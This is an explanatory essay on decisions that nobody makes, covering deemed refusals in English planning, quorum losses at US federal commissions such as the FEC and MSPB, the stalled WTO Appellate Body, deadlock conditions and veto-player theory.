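# The silence problem in governance: what happens when no one is authorised to decide

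## What it means for a decision not to be made

"The silence problem" is an informal name for what happens when people need a decision and nobody makes it. This can happen because nobody has the power to decide, because several people share the power and block one another, because each of them waits for someone else, or because the one person responsible never replies. No single theory covers the problem. Political scientists study vetoes and the issues that governments leave alone. Lawyers study what a citizen can do about an agency that misses its deadline, psychologists study why people hold back from acting, and computer scientists study programs that wait on one another forever. Ethicists study whether letting harm happen is as bad as causing it.

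*The Decision Nobody Made*, a May 2026 blog post on "silence as governance", describes a firm in Bangkok during the 2011 floods. No senior manager ruled on whether staff should keep travelling to clients, so a consultant whose own home was under water had to weigh the danger herself, and rode to work on an army truck. The post calls such silence "a decision made by default", which confuses a decision with a default outcome. The firm carried on because that was what would happen if nobody spoke, and it would have done so whether its managers had weighed the risk or never thought about it.

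### An application with no answer

Someone in England applies to the local council for permission to put up a small building. The council has eight weeks to decide most applications, according to *Determining a planning application*, the government's guidance on the procedure, but the eight weeks pass without a decision.

The council has *authority* over the application, meaning the recognised power to make a decision that binds others. Philosophers disagree about what this power is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* defines a legal power as the ability to create or modify obligations, which fits a planning decision well enough. Another entry in the encyclopedia records a rival view that authority is a liberty to issue directives and enforce them. It matters more to the applicant that a council can hand its planning decisions to a committee, a sub-committee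 or a single officer, so "the council" only partly identifies who decides.

The *default outcome* is what happens if nobody decides. Here the applicant has no permission and cannot lawfully build, which planning officials call a "deemed refusal". The default could instead allow the work. For certain larger rear extensions to houses, under *The Town and Country Planning (General Permitted Development) (England) Order 2015*, the owner may start work once 42 days pass without an answer.

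*Silence* is when whoever was asked or supposed to decide gives no answer. *Deferral* is putting a decision off, either to a set date or indefinitely. An English council that needs longer than eight weeks to decide an application should ask the applicant to agree in writing to an extension with a set timescale. If the applicant has agreed to twelve weeks and hears nothing in week nine, that is deferral rather than silence, because the council has already said it needs more time.

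A *stall* is a state in which a decision is due and no process under way will produce it. Silence is evidence of a stall but not proof, since an officer may already be drafting the decision notice. A stall can also occur amid activity, as when a committee meets every month, takes minutes and writes letters without getting any nearer to a decision.

In England, once the eight weeks are up, the applicant can appeal to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, on the ground that the council has not decided. Planning Portal's *What to do if your application is refused or delayed* warns that appeals take several months and are a last resort. It also says that an appeal takes the decision away from the council, though according to the *Planning and Compulsory Purchase Act 2004 Explanatory Notes*, Parliament intended a short period in which both the council and the minister have jurisdiction.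 An applicant who prefers to wait can get the fee back after sixteen weeks, unless the applicant and the council have agreed on a longer period, but the application remains undecided after the refund.

### Four ways to get stuck

Suppose it is week twelve, and the applicant knows only that no letter has come. At least four things could have gone wrong at the other end.

A decision may go unmade because nobody holds the power to make it. The council may have given that power to an officer who has since left, or to a committee that now has too few members to meet (a lost quorum). The evidence is mostly in the council's rules on delegation and its list of people in post. If nobody on that list could sign a valid decision notice, reminders will achieve nothing. In an emergency, these documents can be unclear too. *The Decision Nobody Made* reports that investigators of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear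 accident could not identify who had the authority to take several critical decisions.

A decision can also go unmade because several bodies share the power to make it and block one another. For some kinds of development, a council that wants to grant permission must first consult the Secretary of State, then wait until 21 days after the minister confirms having all the necessary information. If the ministry thinks a document is missing and the council insists that it sent everything, the 21 days never start, and neither side can complete the process alone. An investigator can identify this kind of deadlock by finding a rule that requires both parties and positions on the record that cannot both prevail. Vetoes in parliaments and coalitions work the same way.

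The third possibility is that an officer and a committee could each decide the application, and each assumes the other is dealing with it. This is harder to spot because nobody objects to anything. In the file, people forward the application or note that a colleague is handling it. One easy test is to make a single named person responsible and see whether a decision follows. If the two parties were blocking each other, naming one of them would change nothing.

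In the remaining case, one person holds the power, needs nobody's consent, has received the request and does not answer. The first step is to confirm that the officer received the application, since it may still be in the post room. The officer's other files can then help explain the delay. If the officer decided forty similar applications that month, overload is a poor explanation for the silence on this one.

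A stalled decision can have several of these causes at once. The officer may be silent because she expects the committee to step in, and the committee may lack a quorum. Sometimes there is no request to put a date on. In the 1960s and 1970s some political scientists wrote about "non-decisions", in which rules, procedures and values filter out a grievance before it reaches anyone with the power to act. McConnell and 't Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, recall this work, including Matthew Crenson's research on inaction over air pollution in Gary, Indiana, and East Chicago. Studying one silent city reveals little, so McConnell and 't Hart recommend comparing places that faced the same problem and responded differently, or at different times.

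McConnell and ’t Hart themselves classify inaction by what drives it. It can be calculated, ideological, imposed by powerful opponents, reluctant (the tools or the money are missing) or inadvertent. Imposed inaction is close to the mutual block described above, and most of the others are reasons why someone with the power might not use it. But they concede that motive is open to dispute. A government that drops a reform under pressure from a lobby looks reluctant, but it has also chosen the easiest course. It makes sense to ask first where the power lies, because that is usually written down and so is easier to establish than why its holder did not use it.

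### Refusing, waiting and being slow

A refusal is a decision. An English council that refuses planning permission must give full reasons and cite the policies it relied on, so the applicant knows what to argue against on appeal. If the council issues no decision, the applicant can argue only that the deadline has passed. American law makes the same distinction. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that a denial is "the agency's act of saying no to a request", whereas a failure to act is an omission without formal rejection.

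The same judgment also helps establish when a decision is due. A federal court can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific act, and a delay cannot be unreasonable if no act was required. The judgment's example is a statute that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write certain rules. A court could have ordered the Commission to issue the rules promptly, but could not have told it what to put in them.

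McConnell and 't Hart define policy inaction much more broadly, as not intervening on an issue that is, or could be, within a body's remit when other interventions were plausible. A government that lets inflation erode a benefit meets this definition, whether or not a statute required an increase, because it could realistically have raised the benefit in line with prices. The definition suits researchers who want to know what governments neglect, but it is too broad to test whether a decision is due, since a government could always plausibly do more. A workable middle position is that a decision is due when a law or a promise sets a time for it, or when events will soon settle the matter without it.

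Some delays are decisions. The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2014) point out in *The Law of "Not Now"* that agencies often postpone rulemaking or adjudication, and that they have considerable freedom to do so because limited resources force them to set priorities. When an agency announces that it will take up a question next year because other work is more urgent, it has made a decision about timing, and critics can challenge its reasons. If it gives neither reasons nor a date, it is very hard to tell whether the agency has deferred the question or is stalling.

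Slow deliberation is also different from a decision not being made. English councils have thirteen weeks to decide a planning application for a major development, or sixteen if it needs an environmental impact assessment, so an applicant in week ten has no grounds yet to complain of delay. Asking what the next step is, who will take it and what will follow from it helps distinguish a slow process from a stalled one, because an official running a slow process can answer.

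### Two hard cases

In the first case, an official deliberately leaves a matter undecided. In India, a bill passed by a state legislature goes to the governor for assent. The governor of Tamil Nadu, R. N. Ravi, delayed ten bills that the legislature had passed twice, then reserved them for the President's consideration. According to Newslaundry's *No timeline, but Governors can’t sit on Bills indefinitely, says Supreme Court* (2025), two Supreme Court judges ruled in April 2025 that governors must act within fixed deadlines, and treated the delayed bills as having received assent. The President then asked the court a series of questions, and in November five judges rejected both the deadlines and the "deemed assent".

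The Supreme Court of India (2025) held that a governor can assent to a bill, return it to the legislature with comments, or reserve it for the President. Courts may not review the governor's choice, but if inaction is "prolonged, unexplained, and indefinite", a court may order the governor to choose within a reasonable time.

A governor who holds a bill without acting on it is better described as stalling it than refusing it, although the effect is the same while the delay lasts, and McConnell and 't Hart have some sympathy with the view that deliberate inaction is a form of action. The governor has chosen to hold the file but has not decided on the bill, and the legislature has received no comments that it could answer. The judges' approach also avoids having to prove what the governor intended. A court looks at the records, the bill's complexity and urgency, and the consultation so far,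 and counts the lack of an explanation against the governor.

An American president can deliberately take no action on a bill without causing a stall. The Congressional Research Service's *Bill Presentment and the Pocket Veto at the Conclusion of a Congress* sets out the constitutional rule that a bill the president neither signs nor returns within ten days, excluding Sundays, becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return, in which case the bill dies. Either way, the outcome is settled on a known date. Whether a deliberate lapse is a stall therefore depends on whether a rule settles the outcome, not on intention.

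The second hard case is the committee that always wants one more study. A 2012 European Union regulation on biocidal products, which are used against harmful organisms, required the European Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors by 13 December 2013. In the summer of 2013, critics said the Commission's draft criteria had no basis in science. The Commission missed the deadline and said it first needed to assess the impact of the various options. Sweden sued, and the General Court of the European Union found in *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015) that the regulation did not require such an assessment, and that even a duty to carry one out would not have excused missing the deadline.

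The ruling shows that the decision was overdue. It does not show whether the Commission had stalled, because the impact assessment might well have ended in a set of criteria. For a committee of this kind, the most revealing evidence is what its members say before a study begins. If they can name a result that would change their vote, and a date by which they expect it, they are deliberating. If the study arrives and they commission another without saying what the first left open, the studies are no longer helping them decide. McConnell and 't Hart list continued indecision "while searching for more information" among the ways policymakers cope with the stress of responsibility, though they also accept that waiting for evidence is sometimes wise. A single request for a study is therefore very weak evidence of stalling, and a fourth is somewhat stronger.

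### Whose inaction?

Suppose a company may sell a new product unless the regulator objects. The company can go ahead if the regulator does nothing, but the product stays unreleased if the company does nothing. Advice to "do nothing" is therefore incomplete until the adviser names who is to do nothing. The outcome also depends on the rule in force. If the company needed approval before selling, the regulator's silence would keep the product off the market.

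The Utah dispute behind the *Norton* case involved inaction by Congress and alleged inaction by the Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency that manages about 23 million acres in the state. Only Congress can designate part of that land as permanent wilderness. In 1991 the Interior Department, to which the Bureau belongs, recommended 2 million acres as suitable, and by 2004 Congress had still not acted. Its inaction left the land protected by default, because until Congress acts the Bureau must manage such areas so as not to impair their suitability as wilderness. Meanwhile, people were driving off-road vehicles across some of them. In 1999 the Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance, a conservation group, sued over what it saw as the Bureau's failure to stop the damage.

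The land kept its legal protection as long as Congress did not act, but the Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance argued that it was deteriorating because the Bureau of Land Management had also failed to act. There would have been no case if off-road drivers had stayed off the land. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Alliance because the statute set a goal for the Bureau but left it to choose the means, so there was no specific act a judge could order.

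## When no one holds the power to decide

The Bureau of Land Management at least had the power to act in Utah. Some public bodies lack that power because they have too few members left to form a *quorum*, the minimum number needed to act. Their staff still come to work and complaints still arrive, but nobody can make a valid decision, even if a judge orders one.

Much of the evidence comes from American federal commissions, which Congress sets up so that several people, often from both parties, decide together. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) compares the rules of 76 of them. An agency with a single head seldom stalls because of a vacancy, since the president can usually appoint an acting head under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act. That Act does not cover most commissioners, so an empty seat normally stays empty until the president nominates a replacement and the Senate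 confirms the choice.

### How a body runs out of members

Bednar and Phillips list fifteen commissions that lacked a quorum at some point between January and 7 October 2025. Eight lost their quorum through a removal, three through a resignation and three through the end of a fixed term. The fifteenth, the National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers, has never had enough members to act. President Obama nominated ten of its thirteen directors, the Senate let the nominations lapse, and neither of the next two administrations nominated anyone.

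Slow appointments can contribute to the loss of a quorum even when the immediate cause is something else. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, has five seats and needs a quorum of three to act. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed two commissioners while another seat was already vacant. If that seat had been filled, the commission would still have had three members after the removals.

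Presidents take longer to nominate commissioners than officials at other agencies, and nominations of commissioners fail more often. Congress has occasionally set a deadline for nominations. When a term ends on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for example, the president has 180 days to nominate someone or send the Senate an explanation and a plan. Bednar and Phillips found some kind of time limit in four statutes, but no meaningful way of enforcing them.

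Resignations can empty a commission quickly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a financial regulator, went from five members to one in 2025. Its former chairman left rather than stay as an ordinary member, two Democrats took academic posts, and a Republican left to head a trade association.

A president may also want the seats empty. In his first term, Trump wanted to abolish the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board and refused to appoint members to it. In 2025 he removed the members of the Inter-American Foundation, the U.S. African Development Foundation and the U.S. Institute of Peace as part of a plan to eliminate all three. Since *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), Congress had been able to protect many commissioners from removal without good cause. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump's removals at two boards stand while the litigation continued. Bednar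 and Phillips expected the Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* and more commissions to lose their quorums as a result.

### What a quorum protects against

Suppose three members of a five-member commission favour option A and two favour option B. If all five attend, A wins. If two of A's supporters are away, B wins by two votes to one, although most of the commission opposes it. Bednar and Phillips call this a countermajoritarian error. They distinguish it from a deliberative error, in which the members present are too alike to raise the points their absent colleagues would have made. Requiring full attendance would prevent both errors, but then B's two supporters could block A by staying at home.

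Where a body's founding documents have no rule, judges have traditionally held that a majority of the members is a quorum and that a majority of those present can act. This compromise would not have saved option A in the example, since three of the five members were present. It works because A's absent supporters can attend next time, whereas a member whom the president has removed cannot.

Vacancies also make it unclear whether a quorum is a majority of all the seats or only of the people in office. If a body has nine seats and five people in office, the first rule requires all five to attend and the second requires three. Legal treatises and court decisions conflict on which rule applies. American company law counts all the seats, but it also generally lets the remaining directors fill vacancies themselves, which federal commissioners cannot do.

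Congress set a quorum rule by statute for 41 of the 76 commissions and left most of the other 35 to make their own. Bednar and Phillips found that the two groups ended up with very different rules.

| Quorum rule | Commissions where Congress set the rule | Commissions whose statute has no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, counting vacant seats | 28 | 6 |
| Majority of members in office | 4 | 9 |
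| "Majority", without saying of what | 8 | 6 |
| Some other rule | 1 | 2 |
| No rule found | 0 | 12 |

The scholars conclude that Congress cares more about deliberation, while commissions care more about being able to keep operating. They want judges to apply the stricter default, counting every seat, wherever the statute is silent or ambiguous. The figures give this proposal limited support, because the scholars themselves describe Congress's preference for fixed numbers as weak, and 28 strict statutes are little evidence of what Congress intended in the 35 that have no rule. Appeals courts have generally let commissions write their own rules. The twelve commissions with no discoverable rule are a problem on either view, because outsiders cannot easily check whether their decisions are valid.

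### What stops and what carries on

Most commissions without a quorum cannot issue regulations, bring enforcement cases or decide disputes. Their staff can often keep doing work the commissioners had already delegated to them. This keeps routine work moving, but civil servants can end up making substantive choices with nobody above them who answers to an elected official. Commissions sometimes record these delegations only in staff manuals or internal files, so the public may not know which powers are still in use.

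Vacancies might have benefits too. A president could use the time to find better candidates, though Bednar and Phillips read the research as showing that presidents mostly use vacancies to gain control. They cite evidence that career staff manage agencies better than political appointees do, but staff often lack the legal power to make major decisions. Their most persuasive point is that a commission that cannot act may be better than one in which a few like-minded remaining members act for everybody.

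Inaction can also bring political rewards. The legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell has argued that President Reagan pleased his conservative supporters by leaving posts vacant at more liberal agencies. Bednar and Phillips mention such rewards but treat them as irrelevant to their question, which is whether the law is working as Congress intended. The rewards are highly relevant to why vacancies last, though, because the person who could end the stall may gain from it.

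### The Merit Systems Protection Board

Federal employees who think their agency has dismissed them unlawfully can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which has three seats. An administrative judge hears the case and issues an initial decision. If neither side asks the Board to review it, that decision becomes final and the employee can go to a federal appeals court. If either side asks for review, the employee has to wait for the Board to rule.

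The Board had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 because the Senate was slow to confirm two presidents' nominees, and 3,800 cases piled up. Some employees tried to take their claims to court instead, but they failed because the Supreme Court had held that Congress, in setting up the Board, meant to take such disputes away from the ordinary federal trial courts. Judges justify such arrangements by saying that a specialist body can build the record and apply its expertise before a court reviews the result, but here there was no result to review. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit still declined to make an exception in *Rodriguez v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2021). It called the missing quorum "a temporary circumstance, not a structural defect", although the Board had by then lacked one for more than four years.

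The delay favoured agencies over their employees. Employees who had lost before the administrative judge stayed dismissed. Even those who had won could be kept out of the office if the agency appealed and judged that their return would be too disruptive, although the agency had to pay their salary in the meantime. Witnesses forgot details or left government. One lawyer said the firm had "essentially stopped filing" petitions for review.

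The Board lost its quorum again in March 2025. Raymond Limon had retired, and Trump had removed another member, Cathy Harris, while his administration was dismissing thousands of federal employees. The head of one side in these disputes could therefore disable the body that decides them, though the timing does not establish why he removed Harris. That year another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, was more receptive to the employees' argument than the Federal Circuit had been, finding "serious questions" about whether the system still worked as Congress intended.

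In October 2025 the Senate confirmed a second member, giving the Board the minimum it needed for a quorum. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026), one of the two members had stepped aside in about 40% of employees' appeals against judges' rulings. Most of these recusals were by the acting chair, Henry Kerner, who used to run the office that investigates whistleblowers' complaints and refers cases to the Board. A Board spokesman said that many of the recusals arose from the backlog and that the rate was not typical.

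When a member steps aside, the remaining one cannot decide alone, so the administrative judge's ruling stands. The employee loses the Board's review but can take that final ruling to the appeals court, instead of waiting for years as under the default before 2022. The Board granted only 17% of petitions in 2024, so most of these employees would probably have lost anyway. But that figure may be a poor guide to the recusal cases, since nearly all of Kerner's recusals involve retaliation against whistleblowers. The new default helps whoever won before the judge, whereas the old one mainly helped the agencies.

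### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission enforces the law on money in federal elections. It has six seats and needs four commissioners to open an investigation, impose a fine or write a rule. It lost its quorum on 1 May 2025, after two Republicans had resigned and Trump had removed a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. Another Republican left five months later, and only two commissioners remained, both Democrats.

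A year into the stall, the Commission's chair explained in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* (Broussard, 2026) that staff were still checking campaigns' financial reports, accepting complaints and recommending which ones to pursue. The commissioners could not vote on those recommendations, write rules or issue advisory opinions, the formal guidance on which campaigns rely. In July 2026, two members of Congress approached the Commission with a request about AI chatbots (CBS News, *Weeks before Election Day*, 2026), but it had no power to make a rule in response.

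Figures for the backlog vary. Broussard told reporters that at least 195 enforcement matters were pending in early March 2026. That spring Public Citizen, a campaign group, cited her for a rise from 154 to 307 over a year, though the totals of 195 and 307 may not count the same things. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) puts the number above 300 by December, with roughly a third of those cases approaching the five-year time limit for seeking civil penalties. Once a case passes that limit, a later quorum cannot recover the penalty, so about a hundred accused campaigns, donors and committees were close to avoiding penalties because of the delay.

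The Commission imposed no fines in its 2026 financial year. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) compares this with about $3.6 million in 2022, but adds that fines had been falling every year since. The lost quorum explains why there were no fines in 2026, but only part of the decline since 2022.

People who have worked at the Commission disagree about how the stall affected behaviour. Weintraub told NOTUS that it "makes following the law optional". Brad Smith, a former Republican chair, replied that no decent lawyer would advise a client to break the law because there was no quorum. Both could be right, since the law remains in force and campaigns differ in how much risk they will take. Cautious campaigns also lose out, because people who want to comply can no longer get proper guidance, as Weintraub pointed out to Michigan Public (2025). Sean Cooksey,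 another former Republican chair, rejected the premise that more regulation of political speech is good, and for people who share that view, an idle Commission is welcome in itself.

Some enforcement can proceed without the Commission. The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, as Garrett (2025) of the Congressional Research Service notes. When the Commission fails to act, complainants can in some circumstances sue the alleged offender themselves, but they must then do the work and bear the cost.

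Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026, more than nine months into the stall. The matter had become urgent for Republicans by November, when they lost their Senate majority in the midterm elections. *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a letter in which former Republican commissioners warned that Democrats could block the nominees "indefinitely". The Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December 2026, and confirmation would give the Commission exactly four members. The campaign group Issue One treated the quorum as restored in a press release that day, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, but issued it before the vote.

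### The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body

A stall at the Federal Election Commission benefits the accused campaign, which usually had no part in causing it. A government that loses a case in the World Trade Organization (WTO), however, can itself cause the stall.

When one member of the World Trade Organization accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the case and issues a report. The losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear each appeal. Governments fill the seats by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The United States repeatedly blocked appointments, complaining that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers. In December 2019 the Appellate Body was left with one member, too few to hear new appeals, and that member's term ended in November 2020.

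Governments can still appeal against WTO panel rulings, even though nobody is able to hear the appeals. A panel's report has no binding effect until the organisation adopts it, which it cannot do while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore stop a ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal, a tactic trade lawyers call "appealing into the void". In November 2022, for example, a panel upheld the European Union's complaint against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Indonesia appealed the following month and could keep the ban without defying a binding ruling.

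The default favours whichever government wants to keep the disputed measure. After years on a case, the complaining country still has no authorisation to retaliate. In 2020 the European Union and a group of other members agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead. This binds only the governments that joined, which did not include the United States or Indonesia. The EU also changed its law in 2021 to let it retaliate against a country that blocks a case in this way. Such threats are credible mainly when they come from large economies.

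### Repairs, and the risk of minority rule

The simplest remedy is to let members stay after their terms end until a successor arrives. Of the 76 commissions that Bednar and Phillips studied, 58 have such a "holdover" rule, and 25 of those rules set a time limit. These rules don't help when members are removed, and they can't make anyone stay. Limon could have remained at the Merit Systems Protection Board for another year after his term expired, but he left on the last day of his term.

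Another approach is to lower the quorum in an emergency. The Consumer Product Safety Commission normally needs three of its five members to act. If vacancies leave only two, those two can act for six months, which let the commission keep working after Trump removed three commissioners in May 2025. Congress wrote that rule, but other bodies have relied on their own looser rules or interpretations. After Trump removed all but one member of the National Credit Union Administration's board, the agency maintained that one person was a quorum.

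Commissioners can also delegate their powers before they lose their quorum. At the Federal Trade Commission, some powers pass to the last remaining commissioner, or to the general counsel if no commissioner is left. Such delegation has limits. In 2007 the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, expected to fall from three members to two. It delegated all its powers to a three-member group so that two could continue after the third left. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the statute required three members throughout, which undercut two years of decisions by the remaining pair. The Court did not disturb earlier delegations to staff.

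The objection to smaller quorums and delegation is that they let a minority rule. This is especially serious when one person can choose the minority. A president who removes the members who disagree with him and leaves one who agrees turns a commission into an agency with a single head, which Congress decided against. At the Federal Election Commission, an emergency quorum of two would have kept the agency open through the 2026 elections, but with two Democrats judging complaints against both parties' candidates.

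Bednar and Phillips hope that a strict quorum will restrain presidents, because presidents need a working commission to carry out their policies. That seems right for a president who wants to redirect an agency. The labour board, for instance, lacked a quorum for almost eleven months before the Senate confirmed two new members in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Regains Quorum as Senate Confirms Trump Labor Slate* (2025) predicted that the board would pursue a more employer-friendly agenda. But a president who wants an agency to do nothing has no such reason to keep a quorum, and a strict quorum makes it easier to stop the agency from acting.

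In *Quorum Rules in the Face of Presidential Removal*, Bednar and Phillips propose treating rulemaking and individual disputes differently when a commission lacks a quorum. They would let rulemaking stop, because Congress wanted several people to deliberate over rules. For the longer term, they would let people with cases before the commission move them to a federal court, and let members stay on longer after their terms expire if the commission would otherwise lose its quorum. They also argue that a president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed rules out removals that would destroy a quorum. The Supreme Court may well reject this argument, because it has relied partly on the same duty to justify the removal power.

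Opening the courts would help a dismissed employee more than an election regulator with a hundred cases about to expire. Congress could keep those cases alive by pausing the five-year time limit whenever the Commission lacks a quorum. This would not give two commissioners the power to decide the cases, but it would leave people under investigation uncertain for longer.

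## When several parties must agree

A commission that regains its quorum can vote, but its members may still disagree, and the law may also require another body's consent. A decision can therefore stall even when everyone whose agreement is needed is in post, because of how their powers are arranged. They may all be willing to accept the same outcome but each wait for another to act, or they may want different outcomes and each be able to block the others. A remedy that ends the waiting does little to resolve a disagreement.

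### Waiting in a circle

Computer scientists studied mutual waiting after programs began to share machines and sometimes froze together. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) describes a program that is updating a file and needs the disk to continue, while a second program controls the disk and is waiting for the updated file. Neither will ever finish, although the machine has everything they both need.

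Such a deadlock arises only when four conditions are met at once. Each program has exclusive control of what it uses, and keeps it while waiting for more. Nothing can force a program to release what it holds early. The programs also wait in a circle, each holding something the next one needs.

The same conditions can hold between offices. Suppose a company wants to build a jetty and needs a safety opinion from the harbour authority and a wildlife opinion from the environment agency. Each body has done its analysis and has no objection, but wants to read the other's opinion before issuing its own.

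| Condition | At the two agencies | One way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive control | Only the harbour authority can give the safety opinion, and only the environment agency the wildlife opinion | Let a joint panel give either opinion |
| Holding while waiting | Each agency keeps its own opinion back until the other's arrives | Make each agency send its opinion before it asks for the other's |
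| No forced release | Nobody can take the file away from either agency | Let a minister take over the file and give the missing opinion |
| Circular waiting | The harbour authority waits for the environment agency, which waits for the harbour authority | Fix an order, with the safety opinion first |

Any one of these changes ends the deadlock. If the harbour authority has to go first, it gives its opinion on the current design. The environment agency then has the document it wanted and can reply. But the agency's opinion on wildlife may change the design, and the harbour authority would then have to review it again.

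The remedies for computers have drawbacks too. A program that must claim everything at the start may leave much of it idle for long periods. Taking a processor away from a program does little harm, because the machine can save the program's place, but interrupting work on a disk file can waste what the program has done so far. Exclusive control often exists for a good reason, since two programs cannot safely rewrite the same file at once. Similarly, two bodies that could both give the safety opinion might contradict each other.

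To find a deadlock, Coffman and colleagues draw a diagram of what each program holds and what it is waiting for. If there is only one of each resource and the other three conditions hold, a closed loop in the diagram proves a deadlock. If there are several interchangeable resources, a loop shows only that a deadlock is possible, because a program outside the loop may finish and free a resource that one inside it needs. Likewise, a firm waiting for any one of five busy inspectors may just be in a queue. To break a deadlock, the operator can abort programs until the rest can run, preferably choosing those whose interruption does the least harm.

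Course notes from the University of Virginia state the four conditions for deadlock in terms of "agents", which makes them easy to apply to people. But people can call each other and agree on who goes first, so two agencies are unlikely to keep waiting for each other unless a rule stops both from acting or officials fear being blamed for acting first.

### Wanting different things

Deciding who goes first won't help if the harbour authority wants the jetty and the environment agency doesn't. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term *veto player* for a person or body whose agreement is necessary for a change. He introduced the idea in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and extended it in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000).

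Suppose policy can be at any point on a line, and three parties must all agree before it moves. Their ideal points are 2, 5 and 8, and each accepts a change only if it brings policy closer to its own ideal. If policy is now at 6, the party at 8 is two steps away, so it accepts only points between 6 and 10. The party at 5 is one step away, so it accepts only points between 4 and 6. No point lies in both ranges, so policy stays at 6.

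| Policy now | Party at 2 accepts | Party at 5 accepts | Party at 8 accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 10 | Only 6 |
| 9 | −5 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 7 to 9 | 7 to 9 |
| 12 | −8 to 12 | −2 to 12 | 4 to 12 | 4 to 12 |

If policy starts at 12, it can move anywhere between 4 and 12, though the party at 8 is indifferent between 4 and 12. Only the starting point differs between rows. A coalition that agrees on nothing in ordinary times may therefore pass a large reform after a crisis, once the existing policy looks bad to all its members.

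The party at 5 makes no difference in any row, because it accepts whatever the other two both accept. Tsebelis says the outer players "absorb" it. Counting veto players can therefore mislead. On a single line, only the distance between the two outermost players matters. For example, in the 1980s France's Socialist president, François Mitterrand, faced a right-wing majority in parliament. He refused to sign the government's ordinances, so the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A president from the majority's own camp would have had the same power to refuse but little reason to use it.

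Players with equal vetoes may still have unequal influence. Suppose policy is at 12 and the party at 2 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It will propose a point just above 4, the lowest the party at 8 will accept. If the party at 8 makes the offer instead, it can get 8.

### Vetoes inside majority rule

A body that nominally decides by majority may still give a minority a veto. In the European Parliament, some amendments need the votes of more than half of all members, present or not. Tsebelis calculates that if a third of the members are away, such an amendment needs three-quarters of those present, and if half are away it needs all of them. The Parliament's leaders tried to limit the problem by holding floor votes on Wednesdays, when more members were likely to attend.

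In the United States, a minority of senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Krehbiel (1996) argues in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* that such rules make gridlock predictable even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. His later book, *Pivotal Politics*, identifies the legislators whose votes are decisive: the one who completes the majority needed to end a filibuster and the one who completes the majority needed to override a president's veto.

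Suppose 100 senators are numbered from left to right, with the president to the right of them all. A bill that moves policy to the right needs 60 votes to end debate, so its supporters must win over everyone from senator 100 down to senator 41. A bill that moves policy to the left will be vetoed, and an override takes two-thirds, so its supporters must win over everyone from senator 1 up to senator 67. Existing policies between the positions of senators 41 and 67, the *gridlock interval*, therefore cannot change. If a president to the left of all the senators takes office, the interval runs from senator 34 to senator 60, and policies between 60 and 67 can now change.

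Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) use family leave as an example. The legislator in the middle wanted a change, but the legislator whose vote was needed for an override would not support it, so the president's veto held. President George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992. Bill Clinton signed one in 1993, within weeks of taking office.

The model may also explain the political scientist David Mayhew's finding that Congress passed about as many important laws when the parties shared power as when one party held all of it. Tsebelis attributes this to the filibuster, which forces the majority party to seek votes from the minority in either case. LegBranch's *The Senate is gridlocked but not for the reason you might think* instead argues that the Senate fails to pass bills because its members are unwilling to put in the effort needed to win. Mayhew's finding is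 consistent with both explanations, since senators could be equally reluctant under divided and unified government. Statistical tests of Krehbiel's theory have also had mixed results.

### The joint-decision trap

A party with a veto may be able to use it to block the veto's abolition. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described this problem in 1988 in an article on German federalism and the European Community. In his *joint-decision trap*, a central body can act only if its member governments agree unanimously or almost unanimously. If existing policy continues by default, a government that benefits from it can keep it in place long after most of the others want to end it, and can also block a change to the voting rule. The trap would be weaker if policies lapsed unless governments renewed them, because the beneficiaries would then need the others' consent.

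Any body that works by consensus runs this risk. Examples include the World Trade Organization, where one government could leave the Appellate Body without members, and the international talks on autonomous weapons.

Governments have sometimes agreed to give up some of their vetoes. For years, members of the European Community took most important decisions unanimously, under an informal agreement called the Luxembourg compromise. They then all consented to the Single European Act of 1987, which introduced qualified majority voting for many decisions. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of laws followed and that the governments completed the single market within five years. He credits the new voting rule, which fits his theory, but the governments had also just committed themselves to a single market, and that commitment may explain both the rule and some of the laws.

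### The arithmetic of many approvals

A project can also fail because it needs too many approvals, even if each approver usually says yes. Suppose ten officials must sign, each signs 90% of applications, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all ten sign is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty officials, it falls to about 12%. For an application to have a 90% chance of getting all ten signatures, each official would have to sign about 99% of the time.

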